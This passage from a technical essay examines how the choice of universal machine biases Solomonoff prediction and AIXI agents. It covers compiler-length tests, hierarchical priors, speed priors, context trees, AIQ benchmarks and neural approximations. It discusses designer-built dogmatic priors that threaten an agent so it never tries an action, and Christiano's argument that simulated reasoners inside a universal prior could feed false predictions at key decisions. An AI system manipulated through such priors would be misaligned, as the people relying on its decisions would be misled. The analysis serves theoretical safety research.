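In his 2005 book, Hutter assumes that natural systems of computation have short compilers for one another. Used as a test of naturalness, this would require short compilers in both directions between a candidate machine and those already accepted as natural. U_bad fails this test. But the test needs at least one accepted machine to start from, and a group of strange machines can also have short compilers for one another. Müller proves that, in the restricted sets where the random walk settles, two machines with ten-bit compilers in both directions have weights within a factor of 1,024 of each other. So the test can extend naturalness from one machine to another, but it can't establish that the first machine is natural. It would also admit some harmful machines, since the machine for a dogmatic prior built around a simple policy has short compilers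 in both directions.

Another approach is to make the language as small as possible. In John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, every program is a function. The bits 00 begin a function definition, 01 applies one function to another, and n ones followed by a zero refer to the variable of the n-th enclosing function, counting outwards. The function that returns its input is therefore 0010. An interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes little more than 200 bits. This gives the theory's unspecified constants definite values. It also limits how much a designer can hide in the language, since an interpreter of that size cannot contain a million random bits.

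Several languages of this kind exist, however, and the length of a function depends on which one is used. Combinatory logic has no variables and builds every function from two basic ones, S and K. Tromp encodes it with two bits for each basic function and one bit for each application. The table gives the lengths of three elementary functions in both languages.

| Function | Lambda calculus | Combinatory logic |
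|---|---|---|
| Return the input | 4 bits | 8 bits |
| Take two inputs and return the first | 7 bits | 2 bits |
| Take two inputs and return the second | 6 bits | 5 bits |

In one language, the function that returns its single input is three bits shorter than the function that returns the first of two inputs. In the other, it is six bits longer. The relative length therefore changes by nine bits between the languages, and a single bit was enough to stop the agent from ever trying lever B. By convention, the last two functions in the table also represent "true" and "false". In the lambda calculus, "false" is one bit shorter than "true" and so gets twice the weight, for reasons unrelated to truth. Restricting the choice to small languages limits the damage from a bad choice, but it does not determine which small language is right.

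### Averaging over all machines

If no machine stands out, one could average over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* does this with a set of weights it calls a hyperprior, and the resulting averages are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors.

Every average is a Solomonoff prior because a mixture of mixtures is again a mixture. The proof of the converse shows how little averaging rules out. Take any Solomonoff prior ξ and any average c over all machines. The average c is one of the hypotheses in ξ and has a positive weight there. Choose a positive number δ below that weight, take δ × c out of ξ, and scale up the rest:

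ξ′ = (ξ − δc) / (1 − δ).

This is again a Solomonoff prior, so some machine generates it. If that machine gets weight 1 − δ and the remaining δ is distributed over all machines in proportion to c, the resulting average is ξ. An average over all machines can therefore put almost all of its weight on one of them, and ξ may already have been the prior of a harmful machine.

The hierarchy does help when the data consist of many separate sequences from one source. After each sequence, weight shifts towards the machines that predicted it well. If the hyperprior gives the true source a weight of 2^(−20), the predictor's total loss exceeds that of the source by at most 20 bits, however many sequences there are. A predictor that starts afresh each time, on a machine where the source has a complexity of 20 bits, can lose up to 20 extra bits on every sequence, or 20,000 over a thousand sequences. How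 quickly the weight shifts depends on the hyperprior, and the paper acknowledges that its method depends on the choice of hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the choice of machine.

An agent's data may not be enough to select a reference machine, because a dogmatic machine and the ordinary machine it was built from make the same predictions until the agent deviates from the chosen policy π. If a hyperprior gives 0.99 of its weight to the dogmatic machine and the rest to the ordinary one, the dogmatic machine's share is still 0.99 after a million training episodes in which every action followed π.

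### One agreed machine and a shared library

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, propose that everyone agree on one reference machine and supply what they know separately. They first argue that every learner needs some initial bias. Suppose an unknown function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18, and maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The 19^16 functions that fit are divided evenly among the 19 possible values at 0. For example, the function that returns its input gives 0, while a certain cubic polynomial modulo 19 gives 9. Experience with earlier functions does not settle which value to predict, because predicting the next function from the earlier ones is another problem of the same form.

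One proposal gives the fixed machine U a second input tape, q, which holds all the information the observer already has, for example a snapshot of the web with every programming language and library on it. Under the prior, U runs random programs that can look things up in q. The length of a predictor's program then measures how accessible the predictor is to this observer. For instance, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but a command to fetch it from q is short. An observer who prefers a different machine can put an interpreter for it in q, where programs can reach it through a short pointer.

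Ebtekar and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which here means how much more the predictor loses than some rival:

loss of the prior with q − loss of predictor p ≤ I(p : x) + constant.

Here x is the data, the constant depends only on U, and I(p : x) is the number of bits by which x becomes less complex when programs can read p as well as q. A predictor whose code contains next year's football results will beat the prior on those results, but nobody can write that predictor today. A predictor with an endless random seed gains nothing from the seed, because the seed contains no information about x. The paper proves that no short program can create such information, so any predictor that beats the prior by much must have had that information in advance.

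This is the best answer so far for a predictor. It replaces the question of which language is simplest with the easier question of what the observer knows. But the theorem is about losses on data that don't depend on what the predictor does, and the choice of U still matters to an agent. If U is a dogmatic machine that runs ordinary programs only when they are preceded by ten ones, the prefix adds about ten bits to the predictor's regret. The agent, however, values any deviation from π at no more than 1/1024, whatever q contains. Programs may read q but don't have to predict it, so a record in q of a thousand people safely pulling lever B doesn't reduce the weight of the threat.

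The library helps more against a bias that nobody designed. If q records that lever B gives a reward of 0.9, environment one has a short program that reads the reward from q. This may remove the five extra bits that kept the agent from trying B.

### The machine as prior knowledge

Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on the machine as a flaw and looked for an objective replacement. He later came to see the choice of machine as the way a predictor's prior knowledge enters the theory. This agrees with what Sterkenburg calls the "Bayesian establishment view", which requires people to hold coherent beliefs and update them correctly but does not prescribe their initial beliefs. The prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others, and nobody can justify them absolutely.

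On this reading, a dogmatic machine correctly represents a belief that nobody holds. The reading also fits the one optimality claim that still holds for AIXI, which is relative to a stated prior. But whoever picks a machine takes a position on every environment in the class, including countless ones they have never considered. They can't check all of these positions, because whether a program will ever give reward again after a certain action is the same kind of question as whether it halts. No general test can therefore find all the threats among a machine's short programs.

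A supervised learning phase instead gives the agent knowledge by demonstration. A teacher chooses the actions for a while and the agent updates its weights on what it sees, then the agent takes over. If the prior gives high weight to environments in which any pull of lever B ends all reward, the teacher can refute them by pulling B once and receiving a reward of 0.9.

Other versions of the threat agree with everything the agent has seen. Suppose the teacher stops at step T. One such version is the hypothesis that every pull of B after step T ends all reward. On a machine that was not designed to favor this hypothesis, a program for it has to contain T. For most values of T near a million this takes 20 bits or more, although a round number such as 2^20 takes fewer, so the hypothesis has around a millionth of the weight of the one without the threat. An agent that otherwise expects 0.9 from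 B and 0.3 from A will avoid B only if the threat has a weight above 2/3, so the demonstrations work on this machine. But a designer who knows T can build a machine that gives the threat a weight of 15/16, and then no demonstration before step T makes any difference.

The learning phase can therefore remove the influence of a prior that was fixed without regard to the lesson. The learning phase also requires the teacher to show every action the agent will need. A teacher can't demonstrate a trap and then continue teaching, so the agent has to learn about traps another way.

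### Weakness instead of length

Michael Timothy Bennett thinks the search for a natural machine is a mistake because simplicity is the wrong standard. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) states that every positive prior on a finite class of hypotheses is within a factor of two of a prior based on code lengths. To see why, give each hypothesis with weight w a code of length ℓ = log₂(1/w), rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds less than one bit, so

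2^(−ℓ) ≤ w < 2 × 2^(−ℓ).

The numbers 2^(−ℓ) add up to at most 1 because the weights do, so by the converse of the Kraft inequality there is a prefix-free code with these lengths. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and code weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The most likely hypothesis is then also the simplest. Reversing the original weights would give a different code, in which the hypothesis that is least likely here would be the simplest.

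The derivation is sound. Wood and colleagues proved an agreement between machines and mixtures that gives an even stronger result for the infinite class of lower semicomputable hypotheses, with no factor of two. An infinite class also brings back a weak form of Occam's razor. As a comment on the post *Against Occam's Razor* points out, the weights have a finite sum, so the hypotheses beyond some point in any list must have a very small total weight. But this holds for every ordering of the hypotheses, so it doesn't determine which ones should come first.

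The first version of *The Wrong Razor*, from April 2026, also considers the reply that the invariance theorem and a natural machine are together enough. It objects that the ranking of policies would still depend on the machine. The lever task supports this objection, since a difference of one bit, or a factor of two, mattered there.

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, proposes choosing the weakest correct hypothesis, the one that rules out the least. He defines weakness using a finite vocabulary of basic claims, each either true or false in any given state of the world. A statement is a set of claims that can all be true together, and its weakness is the number of statements that contain it, including itself.

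He tested the idea on binary addition and multiplication, with four bits of input and four bits of output. A program saw some of the 16 possible strings and picked either the weakest or the shortest logical formula that fitted them. The table shows how often the formula recovered all 16 strings.

| Strings seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
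|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest formula clearly did better with 10 or 14 strings, but the comparison was with the shortest formula in a small logical language. A universal machine can also express addition as a short loop that carries digits, and the experiment did not test such programs.

Renaming the claims leaves weakness unchanged, which is an advantage over length, but adding claims can change it. For example, there might be four kinds of weather: cloudy with wind, cloudy with drizzle, cloudy with snow, and windy with dust. If the vocabulary consists of "cloudy", "windy" and "dusty", two statements contain "cloudy" and three contain "windy", so "windy" is weaker. If "drizzle" and "snow" are added, four statements contain "cloudy" and still only three contain "windy", so "cloudy" is now weaker,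 although the weather is the same. *The Wrong Razor* defines its ideal agent at a fixed embodiment, which would make the vocabulary a fact about the agent's body and not a theorist's choice. This position is coherent, but someone also designs the body of an artificial agent.

Bennett also proves that the weakest correct hypothesis is the most likely to generalise if all tasks are equally likely, but the proof has a problem in how it counts. Suppose a new situation allows two decisions, 0 and 1. The set of correct decisions could be empty, only 0, only 1, or both. The proof counts a hypothesis as successful for every set contained in what it permits, so a hypothesis that permits both decisions succeeds for all four sets and one that permits only 1 succeeds for two. But his definition of a task requires the hypothesis to permit exactly the correct decisions, so each hypothesis succeeds for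 only one set and they tie. One would expect this from the example with 19 numbers too, because when all continuations are equally likely, no rule for choosing between hypotheses does better than another.

Weakness is the right standard when a hypothesis can fail only by forbidding something that later turns out to be required. The 2026 version assumes something close to this, because its proof covers unseen requirements that are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their probabilities unchanged. The agent with the blue and red buttons can also fail by permitting an action, because a policy that permits red may end all reward even though it is compatible with more future requirements.

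### Would a natural machine be enough?

Suppose that some criterion did single out a machine, with short programs for everything we consider simple and no threat added by a designer. In a 2016 blog post, *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, Paul Christiano argued that its prior might still be dangerous. Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and intelligent life could evolve in some of these universes. Those beings might work out that others elsewhere base decisions on a universal prior, which gives weight to the program simulating their universe. If they can control the part of their universe that this program outputs, they can make the output match someone's data until the program has gained enough weight, and then output a false continuation when an important decision depends on it.

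The argument depends on a comparison of program lengths. A program that produces our data by modeling our universe directly must encode both the universe's laws and the place where the data appear, which may be one camera among an enormous number of possible places. The simulated reasoners must also choose which data to imitate, but they can consider only data on which somebody is about to base an important decision. They identify these data by reasoning, which adds nothing to the length of the program.

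Suppose, for illustration, that the laws take 500 bits in either case and that the honest program needs another 300 bits to locate the data. The other program needs 50 bits to specify which part of its universe to print, and the reasoners divide their efforts among 2^200 data streams. The false hypothesis then has a weight of 2^(−750) and the honest one 2^(−800), so the odds are 2^50 to 1 in favour of the false one. If there are 2^260 streams worth imitating, the odds are 2^10 to 1 in favour of the honest one. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the argument shows only that the false hypothesis could outweigh the honest one.

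One reply is that honest programs can use the same shortcut. If a short rule can pick out the data that matter for important decisions, an honest program can contain that rule in place of most of its 300 bits. This reply fails if identifying such data requires reasoning about them at length, because then only a program that contains reasoners can use the shortcut. A second reply is that reasoners in different universes may want different things and push the predictions in different directions. A third is that simulating a universe until it produces such reasoners takes an immense amount of computation. A prior that penalises running time would therefore give the false hypothesis less weight, but the universal prior has no such penalty.

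Choosing a natural machine does nothing to stop such reasoners and may help them. To know how much influence their program has, they must guess which machine other beings use to measure its length, and a natural machine is the obvious guess.

Dominance still protects a predictor. In the example, the honest hypothesis has a complexity of 800 bits, so the expected total squared error is at most about 555, however clever the reasoners are. Their hypothesis also loses weight after each false prediction, once the true data arrive. An agent with a red button has much less protection, because a single false prediction that red is safe could lead it to press the button and lose all future reward.

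## Computable agents and tests built on an actual machine

Building an agent like AIXI requires replacing the exact universal mixture with something a computer can calculate. This involves further choices, such as a time limit, a proof system, a smaller class of environments or a set of training data. Each choice can bias the agent, just as the choice of reference machine can.

### How far AIXI is from computable

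Leike proves that no program computes AIXI, whatever the reference machine. Suppose one did. An environment could then run this program alongside the agent, giving reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts and reward 1 forever after it first deviates. The environment is computable, so it has some positive prior weight w. AIXI always does what the program predicts, so it gets no reward, and by on-policy convergence its expected value eventually falls below w. But every percept so far is the one this environment produces, so its posterior weight is still at least w, and deviating is worth at least w under the mixture. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes it.

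Ties between actions cause part of the difficulty. A program that approximates the values of two actions ever more closely will eventually determine which is better if they differ, but can never establish that they are equal. An ε-optimal agent doesn't need to distinguish ties from small differences, because it can take any action whose value is within ε of the best. Leike shows that an ε-optimal version of AIXI, like some reflective oracles, is limit computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses at the next action eventually stop changing. For a single known computable environment that always returns a percept, an ordinary program can compute an ε-optimal policy, so the rest of the difficulty comes from the mixture, which includes programs that may never return one.

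On some reference machines, even an approximately optimal agent would have to solve the halting problem. Leike defines an environment ν that copies ξ until the agent has observed n ones followed by a zero. From then on, action α gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every step if the n-th program in some list halts, and otherwise the environment stops responding. He mixes ν and ξ with weights of 1/2 and 1/8, which Bayes' rule scales up to 0.8 and 0.2. If the program halts, β is worth at least 0.8 and α at most 0.6. If it doesn't, β is worth at most 0.2 and α at least 0.4. An agent that always stays within 1/9 of the best value therefore chooses β exactly when the program halts, which no computable agent can do.

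### AIXItl and the Gödel prior

Hutter proposed a computable substitute called AIXItl, where t and l are limits on the running time and length of the programs it considers. Each candidate program outputs an action at every step, together with a number that it claims as a lower bound on the value of its own policy under ξ. According to Leike's description, AIXItl works as follows:

1. Search all proofs up to a fixed length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.
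2. Keep every program of at most l bits for which one of these proofs shows that its claims never exceed the true value, after any history.
3. At each step, run all the kept programs for at most t steps each, and take the action of the program with the highest claim.

With l = 100 there can be more than 10^30 programs to run at every step.

The proof search adds its own bias. In the two-lever task, when environment one's program is four bits longer, trying lever B is worth 0.307 and always pulling A is worth 0.3. If the search can verify a claim of only 0.25 for trying B but 0.3 for always pulling A, AIXItl pulls A.

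Leike's Gödel prior uses a machine on which AIXItl cannot verify any program. Let q be a program that lists all the consequences of Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, q never halts. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot then prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that q never halts. The machine U′ runs q for k steps before producing a program's k-th claim and action. If q has halted, U′ outputs a claim of 2, whatever the program. Otherwise it runs the program as U would.

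No value can exceed 1, so a claim of 2 is always false. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that if q halts, no program on U′ passes the check. If it could also prove that some program passes, it could prove that q never halts, which it cannot. So no proof of any length verifies any program, and AIXItl has no policy to run. Even a program that always claims 0 cannot be verified, although its claims are true because rewards are never negative.

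Since q never halts, U and U′ give the same output for every input. U′ therefore needs no compiler to run U's programs, all Kolmogorov complexities are the same, and AIXI acts identically on both machines. A test of naturalness based on compiler length or on the prior itself can't distinguish them in this direction. AIXItl fails because of how U′ is described rather than what it computes.

Stronger axioms, such as those of standard set theory, would solve the problem for this particular machine because they prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But a designer could then make q search for a contradiction in set theory, and Leike notes that the construction works for every formal system that cannot prove its own consistency. The construction relies on the check covering all future steps. Peano arithmetic can prove that U and U′ agree for any fixed number of steps, because the proof only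 has to trace q that far. A check limited to the agent's first million steps would therefore avoid the problem if the search allowed long enough proofs.

Leike considers AIXItl "needlessly complicated". The procedure for ε-optimal AIXI always has a current best action, so one can stop it after a fixed amount of computation and take that action. It needs no proofs, and unlike AIXItl it converges to AIXI as the computation increases. But a real agent must stop and act without knowing whether a little more computation would have changed its choice.

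### Approximations that never converge

Defenders of Solomonoff prediction usually answer the objection that the prior depends on the machine by saying that predictors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. They usually answer the objection that nobody can compute the prior by saying that programs can approximate it. Critics have pointed out a dilemma, because the second reply undermines the first.

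The argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor that assigns a probability to the next bit, a program can run the predictor and always output the bit with the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equal. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n) and the whole sequence a probability of zero. Every computable predictor therefore gives probability zero to some computable sequence, whereas a Solomonoff prior gives every computable sequence a positive probability.

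Two computable approximations may exclude different sequences, and then the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins no longer guarantees that their predictions converge. Suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and a second gives equal weight to the fair coin and to an endless row of zeros. Putnam's rule generates this row of zeros against the first predictor. After both have seen ten zeros, the first still gives another zero a probability of 0.5, while the second gives it more than 0.999. As the zeros continue, their forecasts of the whole future approach the greatest possible disagreement.

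Accepting only approximations that exclude the same sequences would restore convergence, but it would require assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. Alternatively, one could treat the approximations as mere descriptions of the beliefs of an agent whose real prior is incomputable, but it is hard to see how a physical agent could have such a prior.

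The dilemma shows only that convergence is not guaranteed, so two sensible approximations may still agree in practice. If a predictor gives positive weight to every program that runs within some time limit, no program within that limit can generate the sequence that Putnam's rule constructs against it. Two such predictors with the same limit satisfy the usual error bounds for every source within the limit, but a rival agent with more computing power could defeat them.

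### A penalty for running time

The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, replaces a fixed time limit with a gradual penalty. In one simple version, a minimal program p that takes t steps to print x contributes 2^(−ℓ(p))/t to the probability of x, so doubling the number of steps halves the program's contribution.

This makes the prior computable. By the Kraft inequality, the programs that need more than T steps together contribute at most 1/T. A machine can read at most T bits in T steps, so running every input of T bits for T steps gives the probability of x to within 1/T. The calculation always ends, though the number of inputs doubles with each additional step.

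The loss bound now depends on the program's running time as well as its length. If a program of length ℓ prints the first n bits of a sequence in t(n) steps, the predictor's total loss on those bits is at most ℓ + log₂ t(n). For a million bits and a program that takes n² steps, the bound is about ℓ + 40 bits. If the running time doubles with every bit, log₂ t(n) grows as fast as n, and the guarantee is no better than it would be for a sequence of coin tosses.

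Changing the machine can also reduce a program's contribution to a speed prior by more than a constant factor. A machine with one work tape may need around t² steps to simulate t steps of a machine with two. The contribution of a program that took a million steps then falls by a further factor of a million, which is equivalent to adding about 20 bits to the program beyond the length of the header. This factor grows with the running time, so the invariance theorem doesn't carry over to speed priors without further conditions on how fast machines simulate one another.

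A speed penalty reduces the weight of some harmful hypotheses but not others. It heavily penalizes a program that simulates a universe until intelligent life evolves. But the threat in a dogmatic prior takes very little computation, because the environment only has to print zeros after the agent deviates from the protected policy. If that policy is to pull lever A forever, checking for a deviation is also quick, so a designer can still build a machine that keeps the agent from ever trying lever B.

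### Context trees as a small language

Another way to make the mixture computable is to use a smaller class of environments. Joel Veness and colleagues did this in 2011 with the agent MC-AIXI-CTW. "MC" stands for Monte Carlo, because the agent estimates the values of actions from random simulations instead of working through every possible history. "CTW" stands for context-tree weighting, the method that supplies its prior.

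A context tree predicts the next bit of the history from the most recent bits. It branches at the root according to the last bit, then perhaps according to the one before it, and so on up to a maximum depth D. Each branch ends in a leaf, which counts the ones and zeros that have followed that context. If the counts are a ones and b zeros, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is (a + ½)/(a + b + 1), which equals 1/2 when the leaf has no data.

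To encode a tree, we write one bit for each node to say whether the tree branches there. Nodes at the maximum depth D need no bit. A tree whose code is L bits long has prior weight 2^(−L). For D = 2, the tree that never branches has weight 1/2 and the four trees that branch at the root have weight 1/8 each, so the weights add up to 1. For D = 8, there are about 2 × 10^45 trees. The method can still average over all of them exactly, because the probability of the data at each node is the average of two terms, the probability if the node is a leaf and the product of the probabilities at its two branches. The computation per bit is proportional to D.

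The code for trees acts as the reference machine, and a small invented example shows its bias. Suppose an agent can pull lever A or B, each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1, and trees may branch only on the latest action. There are then two possible trees, each with weight 1/2. One pools the counts for both levers, and the other keeps them separate. If A has given a reward of 1 on 3 of 10 pulls and B is untried, both trees put the probability of a reward of 1 from A at 3.5/11 = 0.32. For B, the first tree also gives 0.32 and the second gives 0.5, for an average of 0.41, so the agent tries B. If A has instead given a reward of 1 on 7 of 10 pulls, the probabilities are 0.68 for A and 0.59 for B, and an agent that looks only one step ahead stays with A. The trees' weights don't change while the agent pulls only A, because both trees predict A's rewards equally well.

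No tree can single out an untried lever as dangerous, because every leaf's estimate starts at 1/2. This gives some protection against dogmatic priors, but only because the language is so restricted. The class may exclude environments whose behaviour depends on events more than D bits back, so the agent's prior is not universal and the guarantees from dominance don't apply to those environments.

### Testing agents on random programs

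Legg and Veness needed an actual reference machine for their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a practical approximation of Legg-Hutter intelligence. Legg and Hutter had already suggested testing agents on randomly generated programs and weighting each score by the program's length. The AIQ test omits this weighting because random sampling already makes a program half as likely for each additional bit, so an agent's score is its average over the sampled programs. Sampling also avoids calculating Kolmogorov complexity. In an older test of the same kind, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs.

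The machine runs BF, a language by Urban Müller whose eight instructions move along a tape, change a cell, read, write and loop. At each step the program receives the agent's latest and earlier actions as input. The first symbol it writes is the reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, and the next is the observation. For example, a program that reads one symbol and writes it back rewards the agent according to the number of its action. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can be stochastic.

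To deal with programs that don't stop, Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a single interaction. About 90% of programs passed. They also discarded programs without both a read and a write instruction, which removes many environments that the agent can't influence. These rules change the weights of environments, so they are part of the prior, as the language is. In a sample of 200,000 accepted programs, nearly 40% had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting as environments, and many of those with around 30 symbols incomprehensible.

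Their main experiment used five different symbols and, for all agents except the much slower MC-AIXI, 10,000 sampled programs per test. With 100,000 steps in each environment, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

- Random, which chooses its actions at random and scored zero.
- Freq, which usually takes the action with the best average reward and ignores observations.
- Q(0), a simple form of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation.
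- Q(λ), which passes information about a reward back to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, an implementation of the agent with context trees.

Legg and Veness expected this order. With fewer steps, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its place in the order because it learned slowly. In runs of 50,000 steps, giving MC-AIXI more simulations for planning consistently raised its score. Greater context depth seemed to stop helping at about 8, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

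Legg and Veness then varied the machine. They used 2, 10 and 20 symbols, gave observations more cells, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the limit on computation. The results stayed qualitatively the same, which is some evidence that small changes to a simple machine don't change the ranking of ordinary learning agents. But all the variants are closely related versions of one language, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried no others. They take some hope from having obtained these results with the first language they tried.

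The sample size also limits the test. An environment with weight 2^(−20) has only about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 sampled programs. If this environment were twenty bits simpler in another language, it could dominate the score there, and the BF results would not show this.

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) reproduced the results only in part. It repeated the test with the default settings, then with different numbers of actions and observations. The scores of Freq and the three forms of Q-learning agreed well with the originals, but those of MC-AIXI, the highest-scoring agent in the original ranking, differed. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judged the AIQ test the most suitable practical candidate at the time, despite several known limitations.

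### Networks trained on random programs

Random programs can also provide training data. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the output of programs run on a universal machine, with limits on the programs' length and running time. They aimed to approach Solomonoff's predictor by gradually relaxing these limits while enlarging the network and the training set.

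Li and Teng explain why this could work. Suppose each training sequence comes from an environment ν drawn with probability w(ν), and the network ρ is trained to minimise its average loss in bits. That loss is the entropy of the mixture ξ, which doesn't depend on the network, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from ξ to ρ, which is zero only if the network predicts exactly as ξ does. A perfectly trained network would therefore be a Bayesian predictor whose prior is the distribution of its training data. If the data come from random programs, the programming language and the limits on the programs determine this prior.

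Real networks don't reach the minimum. If the divergence is at most η bits, the extra error is only of the order of η on average over the training prior, though it can be enormous in a rare environment. Li and Teng also ask what happens if the test uses a different prior w′. If no environment has more than C times its training weight in the test, the average total squared error exceeds that of the best predictor for the test by at most

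0.693 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

They apply this to a change of reference machine. If c is the largest difference in complexity that the invariance theorem allows, an environment's weight 2^(−K) can change by a factor of up to 2^c. The sum of all the weights can also change by a factor of up to 2^c, so once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, each can differ by a factor of up to 4^c.

If a network loses 0.001 bits more per symbol than the ideal predictor on sequences of 10,000 symbols, then η, the total extra loss over a sequence, is 10 bits. The table gives the bound on extra squared error for this network and for an exact predictor.

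| Compiler constant c | Largest change in weight, 4^c | Bound for an exact predictor | Bound for η = 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.4 | 42 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 7,500 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 14 | 7.3 million |
| 100 | 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60 | 139 | about 10^61 |

Total squared error on 10,000 symbols cannot exceed 20,000. For this network, the error bound already exceeds that with a compiler constant of 6 bits, so it guarantees nothing. At 100 bits the bound is still finite and independent of the environment, as Li and Teng emphasise, but it is useless for any sequence that could exist. For the exact predictor, the same 100 bits add only 139 to the bound.

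These are upper bounds, and changing the machine may do much less harm. For example, a machine that ignores its first 100 bits leaves every prediction unchanged, but the theorem gives it the same bound as a machine that favours entirely different environments.

Limited training data cause a further problem, because a network may give probability zero to an event that never occurred in its training sequences. Its expected divergence from the mixture is then infinite, however many sequences it has seen. Li and Teng can still bound the average squared error, and the bound includes an extra term that falls exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. The constants in that term depend on the source and on the length of the sequences, so a designer can't use them to work out how much data is enough. Li and Teng report no experiments in the main text, and they disclose that they used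 AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked and revised.

Their results also suggest a practical remedy. Let q be a distribution over the environments that matter to the designer, and train the network on the mixture

(1 − λ) × w + λ × q.

No environment's weight under q is more than 1/λ times its training weight, so C is at most 1/λ, whichever machine produced w. With λ = 0.1 and η = 10 bits, the bound for the important environments is about 97, compared with 7,500 for a change of machine with a compiler constant of 5 bits. Leike and Hutter used the same kind of mixing to build a dogmatic prior that gave most of the weight to a threat. Here, the mixing ensures that the chosen environments keep at least a tenth of the weight. But the designer has to know in advance which environments matter, and the bound covers only prediction errors. A network that predicts well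 on average over these environments may still be wrong about a lever that an agent using it never pulls.
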